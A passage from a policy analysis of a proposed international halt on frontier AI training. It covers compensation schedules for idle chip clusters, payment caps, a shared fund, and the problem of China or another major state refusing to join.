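| Chip life | Two-year halt | Five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 years | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Developers will argue for a three-year chip life if they expect a short halt and a six-year life if they expect a long one. While the agreement is on standby, nobody knows how long a halt would last, so that is a good time to fix the chip life.

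A developer that owned ten such clusters would be due $4.5 billion a year at the 50% rate, but the cap would cut that to $3 billion, or $9 billion over three years. If its shares had fallen by $150 billion, the payments would cover 6% of the fall. Its largest losses might come in years four and five, when customers would have been buying models several generations newer without the halt, and the schedule provides only for talks about those years. By month 24 both governments would know what their companies had lost, so the talks would have all the problems of bargaining after the halt begins.

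The agreement between the two states could fail before any of this mattered. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, while the chip payments are still running smoothly. A reopener on states' strategic losses could address the pause's falling value. If it applied once the follower could catch up in less than nine months, it would take effect late in the first year on Gan's figures. But inspectors would have to estimate the catch-up time, and each government would have an interest in the estimate.

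A deal between only the United States and China would also leave the common fund short. On the UN scale they would pay $4.2 billion of its $10 billion. They would have to cover the other $5.8 billion as well or accept a halt that lasted only until the next country caught up.

### A halt that a major state refuses to join

Few governments would activate a halt without the United States. If China refused, the United States, the EU and most other countries might still go ahead. In Gan's model, a follower catches up in 12 months if the leader stops alone. American developers would want to resume training by then, so with a four-month notice period the US government would have to decide by month eight whether to give notice.

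A 12-month halt causes a measured loss of $0.9 billion on the example cluster, and the schedule pays $0.45 billion. But Chinese developers would keep improving their models, and customers in countries where those models are legal might move to them. If the American owner found no tenants, it would lose $1.8 billion, four times the payment. The reopener requires two quarters of evidence and 90 days of talks, so a new deduction would come in month nine, after Washington's deadline to give notice.

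China's absence would also take $2.0 billion out of the common fund. If the other members made up the gap, each would pay a quarter more, and the American share would rise from $2.2 billion to $2.75 billion. Legislators are unlikely to approve a contribution that grows whenever another state refuses to sign, so the draft lets the fund shrink.

The draft would also let China join later. A late joiner would receive benefits from the day it joined, with no back pay, and the original cut-off date would apply to its chips. Better terms for latecomers would reward waiting, as China and India found when they held out for a larger ozone fund. But the cut-off date would also make joining late more expensive, because a state that had bought chips for two years outside the agreement could claim nothing for most of them.

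The schedule has no remedy for what the United States would lose if China refused to join the halt. China would gain more than the follower in the two-state example, since it could overtake the leader, but it would owe nothing. Compensation from America's allies would replace little of the American loss, and Congress would see a payment large enough to change China's mind as a reward for refusing.

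As a precaution, the agreement could take effect only once enough states have joined. A threshold based on computing power wouldn't be enough, because if China has 8% of the world's AI chips, as the contribution tables assumed, members could reach a threshold of 90% without it. The agreement would have to name the states that had to join, and each of them would then have a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests named 44 such states, and it has still not come into force.
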